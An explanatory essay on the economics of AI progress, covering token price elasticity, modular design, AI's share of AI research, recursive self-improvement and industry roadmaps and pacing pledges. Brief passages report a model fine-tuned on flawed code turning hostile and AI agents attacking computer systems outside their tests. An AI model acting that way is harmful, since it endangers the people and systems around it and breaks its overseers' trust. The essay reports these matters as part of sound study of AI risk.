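
Several companies often host the same open model at different prices. Demirer and colleagues used this to estimate how price affects use, because differences in ability cannot explain why one host of a model attracts more use than another. They related each host's daily tokens to its price, speed, response delay and maximum text length, in 32,539 observations. The elasticity was 0.55 when they compared all models on the same day. It rose to 1.08 when they compared only hosts of the same model, because better models tend to be both more expensive and more popular, which had hidden part of the effect of price. When they also removed lasting differences between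 hosts, the elasticity was 1.11, with a standard error of 0.22 and a 95 per cent interval from about 0.7 to 1.5.

The elasticity of the whole market is probably well below 1.11. On this estimate, a host that cuts its price by 10 per cent sells about 12 per cent more tokens, but it takes many of them from other hosts of the same model, which could not happen if every host cut its price at once. OpenRouter's software also chooses the host for many requests, partly by price, so some of the measured response is automatic. Demirer and colleagues conclude that a Jevons effect is unlikely in the short run but do not rule one out over several years.

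*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study of 100 trillion tokens by OpenRouter and the investment firm a16z, gives a much lower figure. Across models, a 10 per cent lower price went with only 0.5 to 0.7 per cent more use, which implies an elasticity of 0.05 to 0.07. But this correlation does not control for quality. If one model costs ten times as much as another and developers use both equally because the first is far better, price and use will appear unrelated even though every buyer cares about price. Aubakirova and colleagues do not claim to measure cause and effect, and they see some signs of a Jevons effect among cheap, capable models such as Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash.

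In *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, a supervised paper from New York University's business school, Lisk (2026) tried another way to correct for quality. Companies rarely change a model's posted price, and such changes made up only 0.02 per cent of the price variation in the data. Lisk therefore grouped models by company and tier into 20 products, whose average prices changed more. Because demand can also affect these averages, Lisk used the number and quality of competing products to isolate price changes that demand had not caused.

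The resulting elasticity for a single product was 0.78, assuming that the use observed on OpenRouter is half of the potential market. If the share is two-thirds, the elasticity is 1.10, so whether it is above or below one depends on an assumption that nobody can check.

Lisk's coefficients also imply that if all 20 products became 10 per cent cheaper together, total use would rise by only about 1 per cent. This is weak evidence about total demand, however, because Lisk fixed the size of the potential market in advance and removed any change that affected all products in the same week, such as a general fall in prices.

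Structural claims of a Jevons effect in AI have less evidence behind them. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports an elasticity above one, but that figure comes from a simulation of a 50 per cent price cut and reflects the behaviour the simulation assumes.

The estimates from market data mostly describe how developers choose among models they can already use. Chips gained most of their new buyers over years, as engineers designed products around them. A company that learns today that AI has become cheaper may need months to build it into its work, and daily or weekly prices on OpenRouter cannot capture that response. The studies therefore give little support for an elasticity of 1.5, but they do not rule out one that high in the long run.

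### What token volumes and adoption figures leave out

*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) estimates worldwide AI use at roughly 5 to 7 quadrillion tokens a month. Google alone has disclosed 3.2 quadrillion. OpenRouter handles about 100 trillion, or 2 per cent of the total, and its users are disproportionately software developers. Its weekly volume tripled between August 2025 and February 2026, according to Lisk's data.

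Tokens are a poor measure of useful work, especially when agents use them. Borri and colleagues find that agents' share of OpenRouter's tokens grew from almost nothing in 2024 to about half by April 2026. An agent usually has to reread the record of its earlier steps before each new one. If a task takes 20 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens to the record, the agent rereads 190,000 tokens to produce 20,000 new ones. Providers charge much less for text that a model has recently processed, so revenue grows more slowly than volume.

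Peterson cites Vercel, a cloud platform where OpenAI's token volume nearly doubled between June and July 2026, while the value of those tokens at list prices rose only about 15 per cent. The average token therefore became roughly 40 per cent cheaper, whether through price cuts or because customers chose cheaper models. Taken at face value, the figures imply an elasticity of about 1.25, but they cover one month on one platform, and OpenAI may have won some of the volume from competitors. At companies that already subscribed to ChatGPT Enterprise in June 2025, token output grew about fourfold by March 2026. Many of these customers pay by subscription, so their extra use does not necessarily bring in more money.

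Adoption figures have the opposite weakness, because they count users but not how much each one uses. *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (Fruits and Stout, 2026) reports that by late 2024 nearly 40 per cent of American adults aged 18 to 64 said they used AI tools, a faster uptake than that of personal computers or the internet at comparable stages. The number of users in that group can grow at most 2.5-fold from there, so further growth has to come mainly from heavier use. Businesses have plenty of room to use AI more. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed executives at American firms and found that adoption was widespread but shallow.

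Spending is closer to what the loop requires. The Atlanta Fed (2026), a regional branch of the American central bank, reports that firms spent $1,358 per employee on AI in 2025 and expected to spend $2,068 in 2026, an increase of 52 per cent. If prices fell 13-fold over the same period and nothing else changed, the elasticity ε would be about 1.16. Better models must have caused some of the increase, which would make the true elasticity lower. The comparison is rough because firms do not spend all of this money on tokens and few buy at the lowest price available.

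Broader totals for AI spending can include money that does not come from users. In excessreturnspod's *Full Transcript*, the analyst Azeem Azhar put spending on AI at $110 billion over twelve months, and at an annual rate of $175 billion in June 2026. His total includes what AI companies pay for computing capacity to train models. That spending depends on investors' expectations as well as sales, so it can grow even if customers do not respond to lower prices.

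### Whether buyers stop wanting better models

Besides lowering prices, developers can increase revenue by charging more for each new generation of models, provided buyers always want the best one available. If buyers settle for a model that is good enough, frontier developers have fewer customers to pay for the next generation, much as aircraft makers found few buyers for planes faster than ordinary jets.

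Most developers do not use the best model. Demirer and colleagues scored models on an index that combines eight benchmarks. In December 2025 the best model scored above 0.7, but 90 per cent of tokens on OpenRouter came from models that scored about 0.6 or less. They found a similar pattern on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, whose customers are more often established companies. The models developers used had an average score of 0.51 for programming and 0.32 for translation, where developers paid about $0.17 per million input tokens. For many translation jobs, a better model seems to be worth very little.

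Even demanding users limit what they will pay. In Aubakirova and colleagues' data, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro cost about $35 per million tokens, 18 times as much as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and developers used it about 1/2,600 as much. GPT-5 Pro was new at the time, which explains some of the difference in use.

Buyers do, however, pay well above the lowest price for some models. Nagle and Yue (2025) found that closed models, which only their developers and chosen partners can offer, handled 80 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens at an average of six times the price of open ones. Lisk found that when one product's price changed, the percentage change in use was about 15 times as large for other products of the same kind, open or closed, as for products of the other kind.

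Capability explains only part of this premium. Demirer and colleagues estimate that open models cost nearly 90 per cent less than closed models with the same benchmark score. Buyers of closed models may be paying for abilities that the benchmarks miss, but also for reliability, privacy, customer support or a familiar name. A customer who pays Anthropic more for reliability or privacy, for example, would not necessarily pay even more for a smarter model.

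Two releases in February 2025 illustrate how better and cheaper models can affect demand differently. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then among the best models for programming, use of its predecessor fell by almost as much as the new model gained. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash was fast and cheap but not at the frontier, and its use grew with no visible drop in the use of other popular models. The better model mainly kept existing customers, while the cheaper one seems to have attracted new work. However, Demirer and colleagues could not run an experiment, so a large new customer arriving in the same weeks could have affected the results.

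Over longer periods, buyers have kept moving to better models. The median score, weighted by tokens, rose from 0.30 in January 2025 to 0.44 by the end of the year. GPT-4, the best model available for about a year from its release in March 2023, scores 0.24, so the typical token in late 2025 came from a far better model than anyone could have bought two years earlier. A later version of the study, quoted in asator's *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, compares this with personal computers and smartphones, whose buyers also used most of the progress to get better machines and only some of it to pay less.

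Demand for capability therefore appears to level off for each task, while better models make new tasks possible. Total demand for better models keeps growing as long as the new tasks are valuable enough. But software that sends easy requests to cheap models and only hard ones to the best models is making it easier for customers to pay only for the capability a task needs. Borri and colleagues think this routing helps explain why the price of an agent's tokens has fallen. It also leaves frontier developers dependent on the hardest work.

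### When more AI output does not mean more products

Businesses want tokens for what they can make with them. If AI produces more code, designs or reports than a company can check and sell, cheaper tokens will not increase its demand for long. Suppose a software team spends 40 per cent of its time writing code, and AI makes the writing ten times faster. The time per release falls by only 36 per cent, so the team can finish at most 1.6 times as many releases, and customers have to want the extra ones.

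There are signs of this bottleneck. Borri and colleagues cite research by Suproteem Sarkar, who found in data from the coding tool Cursor that agents shift developers' effort from writing code to supervising it. Baslandze and colleagues found that measured productivity gains lagged behind those that executives perceived. They also found that the gains came more from innovation and higher demand than from cutting costs. That is encouraging for the loop, because new products can create new demand for AI.

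Economists have a standard formula for the demand for one input into a product:

ε = s × η + (1 − s) × σ

Here s is the input's share of the product's total cost, η is the price elasticity of demand for the finished product, and σ measures how easily the input can replace the other inputs (for AI, mainly human labour). The formula assumes the prices of the other inputs stay the same and that doubling every input doubles output.

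Suppose AI makes up 10 per cent of a product's cost and η is 1.5. If AI can hardly replace labour, with σ at 0.2, the elasticity of demand for AI is only 0.33. If it replaces labour easily, with σ at 1.5, the elasticity is 1.5. When AI is a small part of total cost, its elasticity depends much more on how easily it can take over work that people do now than on how many more finished products customers want.

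Demand for AI could become more responsive to price as models improve, so elasticity estimates from 2025 may be too low for later years. A model that drafts code for a person to check replaces only some of that person's work, while one that can also test and correct the code replaces much more. The change in demand also depends on products that let businesses hand over whole tasks. In the later version of their study, quoted in asator's *KI ist anders*, Demirer and colleagues describe such applications as still "in their infancy" outside a few industries.

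## Reusable parts, and computers that help design their successors

Engineers who put chips into cars and telephones did not need to know how to make a chip. They bought a microprocessor and followed its data sheet, which listed the signals and instructions it would accept. The manufacturer could redesign everything inside as long as the data sheet stayed accurate. This way of dividing work is called modularity, and it let thousands of firms improve computers at the same time without consulting one another.

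AI developers also build with parts that other people made. Each generation of computers helped engineers design the next, and this related advantage may turn out to be larger in AI.

### Why interfaces speed up improvement

Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark of Harvard Business School gave the standard account of modularity in their book *Design Rules* (2000). Designers first agree on a few visible rules about how the parts of a system connect. Each team can then change the inside of its own part, or module, without asking the others. Their main example is the System/360, a family of computers that IBM announced in 1964. Its processors, disk drives and printers followed common rules, so a customer could replace one and keep the rest. Other firms soon began selling compatible parts.

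Modularity also makes experiments more valuable. If several teams each redesign a modular machine, the company can pick the best version of each module instead of taking one team's whole design, weak parts included. Baldwin and Clark showed that dividing a design into j equal, independent modules multiplies the expected gain from such experiments by √j. With 25 modules, the value of each varies only a fifth as much as the value of the whole machine, but the company gains from 25 choices instead of one, so the total gain is five times as large. However, the company also has to pay for setting the design rules and testing many more parts.

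Chipmakers later put an interface between design and manufacture. In 1980 Carver Mead and Lynn Conway published a textbook with simple rules for the widths and spacings of features on a chip. Designers could follow these rules without knowing the details of any factory. Firms could then design chips without owning a factory, and specialists such as TSMC, founded in 1987, could make chips for all of them.

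The economist W. Brian Arthur took the idea further in *The Nature of Technology* (2009), arguing that every technology combines earlier ones and can become a component of later ones. Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, describe a simulation in which Arthur and Wolfgang Polak combined simple logic circuits at random. Complex circuits appeared only after useful circuits of intermediate complexity had. On this account, a stock of working parts saves labour and also makes possible some inventions that would otherwise be out of reach.

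### How dependencies slow improvement

In *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009) calculated how much the dependence between a technology's parts affects its improvement. In their model, a technology has many components, each with its own cost, and changing any component affects d components, including itself. Each attempt at improvement picks a component at random and draws new costs for the d components it affects. Engineers keep the change only if their total cost falls.

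Suppose that new costs are equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and one. If d is 1, the chance that a new cost beats the current cost c is simply c, so once the cost has halved, another success is half as likely. If d is larger, all the new costs together have to come in below the old total, and the chance of that is proportional to c^d. Halving the cost then makes the next success 2^d times less likely. After many attempts t, the cost follows a power law:

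c ∝ t^(−1/(γd))

Here γ measures how hard it is to improve a component even in isolation, and equals 1 in this example.

| Components affected by each change (d) | Cost after twice as many attempts | Attempts needed to halve the cost | Attempts needed to cut it tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2 times as many | 10 times as many |
| 3 | 79% | 8 times as many | 1,000 times as many |
| 10 | 93% | 1,024 times as many | 10 billion times as many |

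Many manufactured goods resemble the middle row, with costs that fall by about 20 per cent each time output doubles. The number of components does not affect the long-run rate, so a huge machine with few dependencies can improve as fast as a small one. If some components have many more dependencies than others, the slowest to improve eventually make up most of the cost. A technology with a single bottleneck of this kind improves in rare, large steps.

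Real engineers do not search at random, and McNerney and colleagues concede that an intelligent designer should do better than their model. They also hold the design fixed, although engineers often make progress by removing dependencies. Because γ is hard to measure separately, it is hard to check the predicted exponent against a real technology. The model is more useful for explaining why entangled designs improve slowly than for forecasting their rate of improvement.

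Basnet and Magee built on it to explain why technologies improve at such different rates, from 3 to 65 per cent a year across 28 fields. Their result is

yearly rate of improvement = A × K / d

K is the rate at which the world's stock of usable engineering ideas grows, and is the same for every technology. A is the exponent relating performance to the size of the parts, ignoring its sign. Computations per second in a given volume vary with the inverse cube of a transistor's length, so A is 3, and making every dimension 10 per cent smaller raises performance by 37 per cent. A blast furnace's capacity grows with its volume and its cost with its surface area, so output per dollar grows in proportion to its length, and A is 1. If K is 12 per cent, a technology with an A of 3 and a d of 1 improves by 36 per cent a year, while one with an A of 1 and a d of 3 improves by 4 per cent.

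The difference in d also has a physical cause. Basnet and Magee cite the engineer Daniel Whitney, who argued that machines carrying power are harder to divide into modules than chips, which carry information. To transfer the most power, engineers have to match a source to the device it drives, so they cannot design the two separately. They also use single parts for several purposes to save weight. Whitney also counts waste heat as an unwanted interaction, so chips lost some of their advantage when Dennard scaling no longer kept heat in check.

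### What AI developers can swap and reuse

A language model has an unusually simple interface, since it takes in text and returns text. A company whose product uses one model can often switch to another by changing a few lines of code, although it may have to rewrite its instructions to the model. Developers can often swap the tools that agents use, such as web search or a program that runs code, in the same way. Widely shared software such as PyTorch also lets researchers describe a network once and train it on different chips.

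Researchers can also combine improvements to the training process. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, volunteers try to train a small language model to a fixed level of error in the least time. Each record builds on the previous one's published code. The Decoder reports that 82 steps made training 33 times faster, an average gain of about 4.4 per cent per step. These gains already account for any overlap between improvements. Gundlach and colleagues, by contrast, measured improvements separately and found that the gains shrank when they combined them.

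METR estimated, very roughly, that each 1 per cent gain took people 16 hours, most of it spent on ideas that failed. If that held throughout, the 33-fold gain took about 5,600 hours, or nearly three years of one person's working time. It would have taken much more labour if every entrant had had to start from nothing. But the contest uses a small model that trains in minutes, and developers cannot test ideas as quickly on a frontier model.

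Open models are reusable parts in a stronger sense. A developer can fine-tune one, or train it further on a smaller set of examples, for a tiny fraction of the original cost. In 2025 Benjamin Laufer, Hamidah Oderinwale and Jon Kleinberg mapped the family trees of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The trees were sprawling and varied widely in size. Two models with the same parent tended to resemble each other more than either resembled the parent, which suggests that developers were adapting models in similar directions. Later models were more likely to support only English. The researchers compared the models' descriptions and documentation, not their performance, so the study is good evidence that developers reuse models but does not establish that each generation is better than the last.

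Most of the best models are not on such a website. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the top closed model led the top open one by 3.3 per cent in March 2026, up from 0.5 per cent in August 2024. The ratings come from a public site where people choose the better of two answers. If the percentage refers to the rating itself, 3.3 per cent is about 48 points, and people would prefer the closed model's answer about 57 per cent of the time. Outsiders can also copy some of a closed model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model to imitate its answers. Reuse therefore spreads existing capabilities quickly, but it does less to help outsiders advance the frontier, because the leading companies no longer publish many of their methods.

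### Why engineers cannot swap the parts of a network

The parts inside a trained network have no equivalent of a data sheet. Training adjusts billions of parameters together, and each can contribute to many abilities. D. Sculley and colleagues at Google described the problem for older machine-learning systems in a 2015 paper on hidden technical debt. They used the name "Changing Anything Changes Everything" for the principle that if one input changes, the best weights for all the other inputs may change too.

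The same effect is more surprising in modern language models, where training on one narrow task can change behaviour far outside it. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code that contained undisclosed security flaws. The resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20 per cent of a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, while the original model gave none.

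Some of a network's skills can be separated from the rest, however. Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues found in 2022 that they could fine-tune a model for a task, subtract the original parameters from the new ones, and add the difference to another copy of the original model. The copy gained much of the skill. They could also add several skills this way, or subtract an unwanted one. But the method works only for models descended from the same base, because the parameters of separately trained networks don't correspond to each other.

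In McNerney and colleagues' model, a change to a network's parameters would have a very large d. If developers changed parameters at random, they would make almost no progress. Training avoids this by calculating how a small change in each parameter would affect the error, then adjusting them all at once. Dependencies therefore do little to stop developers from reducing the total error. But they make it hard to be sure that correcting one fault has changed nothing else, so developers have to retest the whole model after each correction.

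They also limit what developers can carry over from one generation of models to the next. A chip designer can put a proven circuit into a new processor, but an AI company that trains a new base model from scratch has to repeat the later stages of training and pay for the computation again. It can still reuse the data, the software and the practice problems.

### Chips that earlier chips helped design

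Engineers drew the first integrated circuits by hand. As chips grew more complex, engineers came to rely on software that simulates a circuit, places its components and routes the wires between them. A designer can now describe in code what a circuit should do and let a program produce much of the layout. Nobody could lay out billions of transistors by hand. This software runs on computers, so for decades better chips have helped engineers design better ones.

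Even with this feedback, progress did not accelerate, and sustaining it took more and more research effort. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that doubling the density of chips took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers, and found that it grew by about 7 per cent a year.

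The increase would presumably have been far greater without design software. But each generation of chips brought new problems in physics, materials and manufacturing, and the work saved in design did not make up for them. The McNerney model suggests why steady improvement can need ever more effort. In the model, as on any learning curve, costs fall by a fixed percentage every year only if the number of attempts grows exponentially.

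### How much AI research AI does

AI can help with more of the work than chip design software could, because AI research consists largely of writing code, running experiments and reading the results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff wrote everything themselves until 2023, then copied short pieces of code from chatbots, and since 2025 have used agents that write and edit whole files.

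In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research its model Claude does. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the work, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Leading means that Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In over 90 per cent of the work, Claude either leads or works at the next level down, doing large parts of a task under close direction. Claude is not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

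To build the index, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from internal records and sorted them into 542 categories, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated it was. The ratings are not independent, because Anthropic's model was judging its own contribution. The rise since February is probably more reliable than the 26 per cent figure, provided the ratings were equally lenient throughout.

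OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, agents in the research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. This figure measures running time, so an hour spent on a failed attempt counts as much as an hour spent on a successful one. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed someone to intervene. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the text that agents wrote. Researchers also ran more experiments per person than at any time since January 2025, but OpenAI notes that its computing capacity grew considerably over the same period.

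Research as a whole has sped up much less than one might expect from these figures. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But in its August 2026 risk report, the company judged that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

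A rough calculation shows how both can be true. Suppose each level's share of tasks matches its share of researchers' time. If the 26 per cent of tasks that Claude now leads took no human time, and Claude cut the time for the next 64 per cent by a third, researchers would still need 53 per cent of the original time, so they would work 1.9 times as fast. One step that now holds Anthropic back, described in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, is that people have to review all the code Claude writes. Experiments also take time to run on chips, however quickly someone writes the code for them.

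Self-reported estimates are higher but less trustworthy. In a survey about Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic staff reported that their own productivity had increased about fourfold. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses an earlier Anthropic report, warns that people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such surveys. It also objects that the report overlooks how much AI could accelerate research before automating all of it.

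### Whether the feedback sustains itself

Better AI speeds up research, which produces better AI. Whether this leads to ever faster progress depends on how much of each gain survives a trip around the loop. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Tom Cunningham of METR and eight other economists derive a condition for what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress speeds up even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stay fixed. Three quantities multiplied together have to exceed one:

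return to research × gain in research effort per ECI point × ECI points per unit of algorithmic efficiency

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. The economists assume that efficiency and effort both triple each year, so the return is 1. They use Epoch's data, in which the ECI rises by about 6.5 points when training compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7), and assume that an equal gain in algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. The condition then holds if one more ECI point raises research effort by about 15 per cent.

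They estimate that each additional point raised engineers' productivity by roughly 9 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little measurable help. The estimate assumes that productivity has since risen fourfold, as Anthropic's staff reported. At that rate, a gain of one point would eventually lead to a further 0.56 points through faster research, which would lead to another 0.32, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 points. The feedback would more than double the effect of every improvement from outside the loop, but it would die out without such improvements.

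*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the same threshold with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for infections. If the number is above one, the effects of an improvement grow from one development cycle to the next, and if it is below one, they fade. A laboratory could therefore cross the threshold before anyone notices an acceleration. Progress can be very fast even below the threshold if spending and computing power grow quickly enough.

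The economists' conclusion depends heavily on its inputs. They consider the fourfold figure an overestimate. If research is at most twice as fast, as Anthropic's risk report suggests, each point added no more than about 4 per cent. But Ho's best guess is that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, which would raise the return to research to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to roughly 8 per cent, just below the economists' estimate of the gain per point. An average over 16 points also hides any recent change. If the pace had doubled entirely over the last four points, each would have added 19 per cent, well above the original threshold of 15. The economists themselves think the gain per point has been rising. In a note published by METR (2026), two of them call the calibration very loose and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

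Between the early 1970s and 2014, chip density doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled about four times, a return of roughly five by the same ratio. AI's return is lower, at one or two, so its algorithmic progress depends more on rapidly expanding research, although a doubling of chip density is not equivalent to a halving of training compute. If research effort grew by only 7 per cent a year, as it did in the chip industry, a return of one would improve algorithms by only 7 per cent a year. AI developers therefore need the extra research effort that AI can provide more than chipmakers needed design software, unless they can keep tripling their spending on people and computers.

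AI may also speed up only some parts of the research. If half of a model's training computation went to a process that agents could not improve, total efficiency could at most double. Progress would speed up and then stall, like that of a technology with a bottleneck in the McNerney model. Agents probably help most where a computer can check the result with little computation, as when they make existing code run faster, and least with new designs that take a large training run to test. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent to a robot that helps to pick apples, reflecting the common observation that agents so far collect only the low-hanging fruit. In the NanoGPT contest, where testing takes little computation, METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a highly optimised record, and they made only small contributions.

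Revenue from better models could close the feedback loop where research alone does not, because it pays for more chips and experiments. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, combine this economic feedback with feedback between different fields of research. In their simulation, growth becomes infinite within six years if AI fully automates software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors. No real economy can grow without limit, so the result is best read as a sign that the combined feedback can outweigh diminishing returns. The simulation also assumes full automation of software research, which is still well beyond what Anthropic and OpenAI report.

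## Industry roadmaps and coordination

Standard interfaces let chip firms work separately but did not ensure that they finished at the same time. A new generation of chips needed new machines for printing patterns, new light-sensitive coatings, purer materials and new test equipment. If ten suppliers each had an independent 90 per cent chance of being ready in a given year, the chance that all ten would be ready would be 35 per cent. A supplier that finished early could sell little until the others caught up.

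The chip industry reduced this risk by publishing a shared technical timetable. AI companies have no such timetable, and most of what they agreed on in 2026 concerns safety and how to slow AI development.

### From SEMATECH to the international roadmap

American chipmakers began planning together because they were losing to Japanese competitors, and by the mid-1980s they no longer held a majority of the world market. *Government as Network Catalyst* (2019) describes how Congress and industry leaders responded by creating SEMATECH (short for Semiconductor Manufacturing Technology), a non-profit research consortium meant to improve manufacturing and keep shrinking transistors. Fourteen companies founded it in 1987, and the federal government paid about half the cost. The members did not want to share their best processes, so SEMATECH soon concentrated on equipment, which all of them had to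 buy.

Equipment makers had to know what to build and by when. According to *Prolegomena To Any Future Device Physics* (2021), work on this began at a workshop in 1991, when Moore chaired the technology work of the Semiconductor Industry Association, and the first national roadmap followed in 1992. Hundreds of scientists and engineers from companies, universities and government contributed. They projected the technology 15 years ahead and drew up a separate roadmap for each major part of the manufacturing process, according to Spencer and Seidel's *International Technology Roadmaps*.

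The contributors assumed that features would keep shrinking on schedule, then worked out what each tool and material would have to achieve in each year. For example, if a chip with lines 100 nanometres wide works only when each layer lines up with the one below to within a third of that width, toolmakers know they need machines accurate to about 33 nanometres by the year that chip is due.

The tables also marked how close each requirement was to a solution. Semiconductor Digest reports that in the 1999 edition, a white box meant a solution existed, a yellow box meant researchers were pursuing one, and a red box meant nobody knew of one. The red boxes showed researchers where a new idea would be worth most. In the early 2000s, most of the red areas began no more than five years ahead. Density still kept improving through the 2010s, so engineers repeatedly found solutions they had not known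 of a few years earlier.

Trade associations from Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan joined the American one in 1998, and the national roadmap became the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors. Its final edition appeared in 2016, when only a handful of companies could still afford the most advanced factories. Ho and colleagues used its successor, the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, to estimate how far chips can still improve.

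### Whether Moore's law made itself true

Moore came to think that his forecast had helped bring about the progress it described. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) quotes his 1996 remark that such a trend "becomes more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every firm expects to fall behind if it does not keep up with the trend. Carver Mead, quoted in *Notes on a New Philosophy of Empirical Science* (2011), said that Moore's law "is really about people's belief system". Schaller (1996), in *The Origin, Nature, and Implications of "Moore's Law"*, noted that people increasingly described the law as a controlling variable in the industry. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie had argued more generally that technical trends persist partly because engineers believe they will.

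Suppliers' expectations could set the pace of chip improvement. For example, a lens maker might be able to develop a new lens in two years at great expense, or for less money in three. The extra expense is worthwhile only if chipmakers will have everything else they need in two years. Each supplier therefore does best to follow the schedule it expects the others to follow. Either schedule can sustain itself, so a widely trusted forecast can determine which one the industry adopts.

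But a shared belief in steady progress can only keep an industry to a schedule that is physically possible and profitable. IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* credits the special properties of silicon and the incentives of a free market as well as the expectation itself. The best evidence of this limit is the roadmap's own failures. Its 2001 edition projected processors running at more than 11 gigahertz by 2010, but clock speeds levelled off near 3.5 gigahertz. The same firms, following the same roadmap, kept increasing transistor density for years because the leakage and heat that limited clock speeds had not yet prevented it.

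The roadmap followed progress as well as leading it. *A Universal Multi-Hierarchy Figure-of-Merit for On-Chip Computing and Communications* (2016) notes that the international roadmap's editors revised their predictions several times to match a slowing trend. In the 1990s, revisions had instead moved target dates earlier. The 1994 edition scheduled 100-nanometre technology for 2007, the 1997 edition for 2006 and the 1999 edition for 2005. Firms had good reason to beat a date that their competitors could also read, so the roadmap probably served more as a minimum speed than as a timetable. Mollick likewise argues that foreign competition established Moore's law as a fact in the industry.

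### What AI developers have instead

Scaling laws serve some of the purposes of a roadmap within a single company. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI said it had predicted the model's final loss from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. But each company fits a curve to its own data and methods, and outside suppliers can't use that curve for planning unless they can see it.

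Nvidia comes closest to publishing a roadmap for suppliers. In March 2025 it announced its main AI chips for the next four years: Blackwell Ultra in 2025, Rubin in 2026, Rubin Ultra in 2027 and Feynman in 2028. It also announced that a rack of the 2027 chips would draw about 600 kilowatts, which gave data centre builders two years' notice to redesign their power supplies and cooling. But this is one company's product plan, which competitors did not help write, and Nvidia has little reason to publish the problems it does not know how to solve.

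AI laboratories also announce dated goals. OpenAI, for example, aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A chip roadmap would have broken such a goal into yearly requirements, such as how long the system must work without help and how much computing power it may use, and marked the ones without a known solution. A date alone gives suppliers much less to work with. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that optimistic forecasts attract funding and talent, so announcing a date may still speed up progress toward the goal, even without a shared plan.

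Benchmarks give AI developers common targets, but only temporarily. Pachocki writes in OpenAI's essay on perplexity that by the time of GPT-4, models had largely saturated the benchmarks used for GPT-2 and GPT-3. Chipmakers, by contrast, could count transistors per square millimetre for decades. Their measures have also lost some meaning, since names such as "7-nanometre" no longer correspond to any length on the chip, but anyone can still compare a new chip's density with an old one's.

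Leading AI companies are also more secretive than SEMATECH's members were, though the difference is smaller than it seems. AI companies publish few of their methods, but SEMATECH's members also kept their best processes to themselves. The main difference is that SEMATECH's members publicly agreed on what they would all need next, while leading AI companies publish very little about their future requirements.

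### Perplexity as a common measure

Pachocki proposes perplexity as a measure that developers could share. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and corresponds to the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. For example, a loss of 0.76 is a perplexity of about 2.1. He expects perplexity to stay informative because, unlike an exam, it has no perfect score that models are about to reach.

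However, the text's own unpredictability sets a floor on the loss, and nobody knows where that floor is. If it is 0.6, a fall from 0.76 to 0.68 removes half of the error that a model can remove. If it is 0.3, the same fall removes only 17 per cent. Pachocki expects visible progress to slow near the floor while each small gain brings a larger jump in ability, so the same drop in perplexity would not always mean the same gain in capability.

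He also concedes that perplexity misses the gains from chain-of-thought reasoning, which accounted for most of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to 2025. Perplexity may still be a better measure than training compute, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee who prefers perplexity for that reason.

Pachocki proposes that developers commit not to pass certain levels of perplexity until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. This is the opposite of how chipmakers used their roadmaps, which gave dates by which they hoped to reach each line width.

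### Agreements and appeals on pace

Several such proposals appeared in 2026, after incidents in which AI agents attacked computer systems outside their tests. On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Pachocki and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. According to Fortune (2026), they asked the American government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary, but did not ask for a slowdown.

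In September, Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies give outside evaluators access like an employee's, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, and that governments seek an understanding with authoritarian states. He thinks that even one or two extra years before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers spend them making models safer. According to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026), the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

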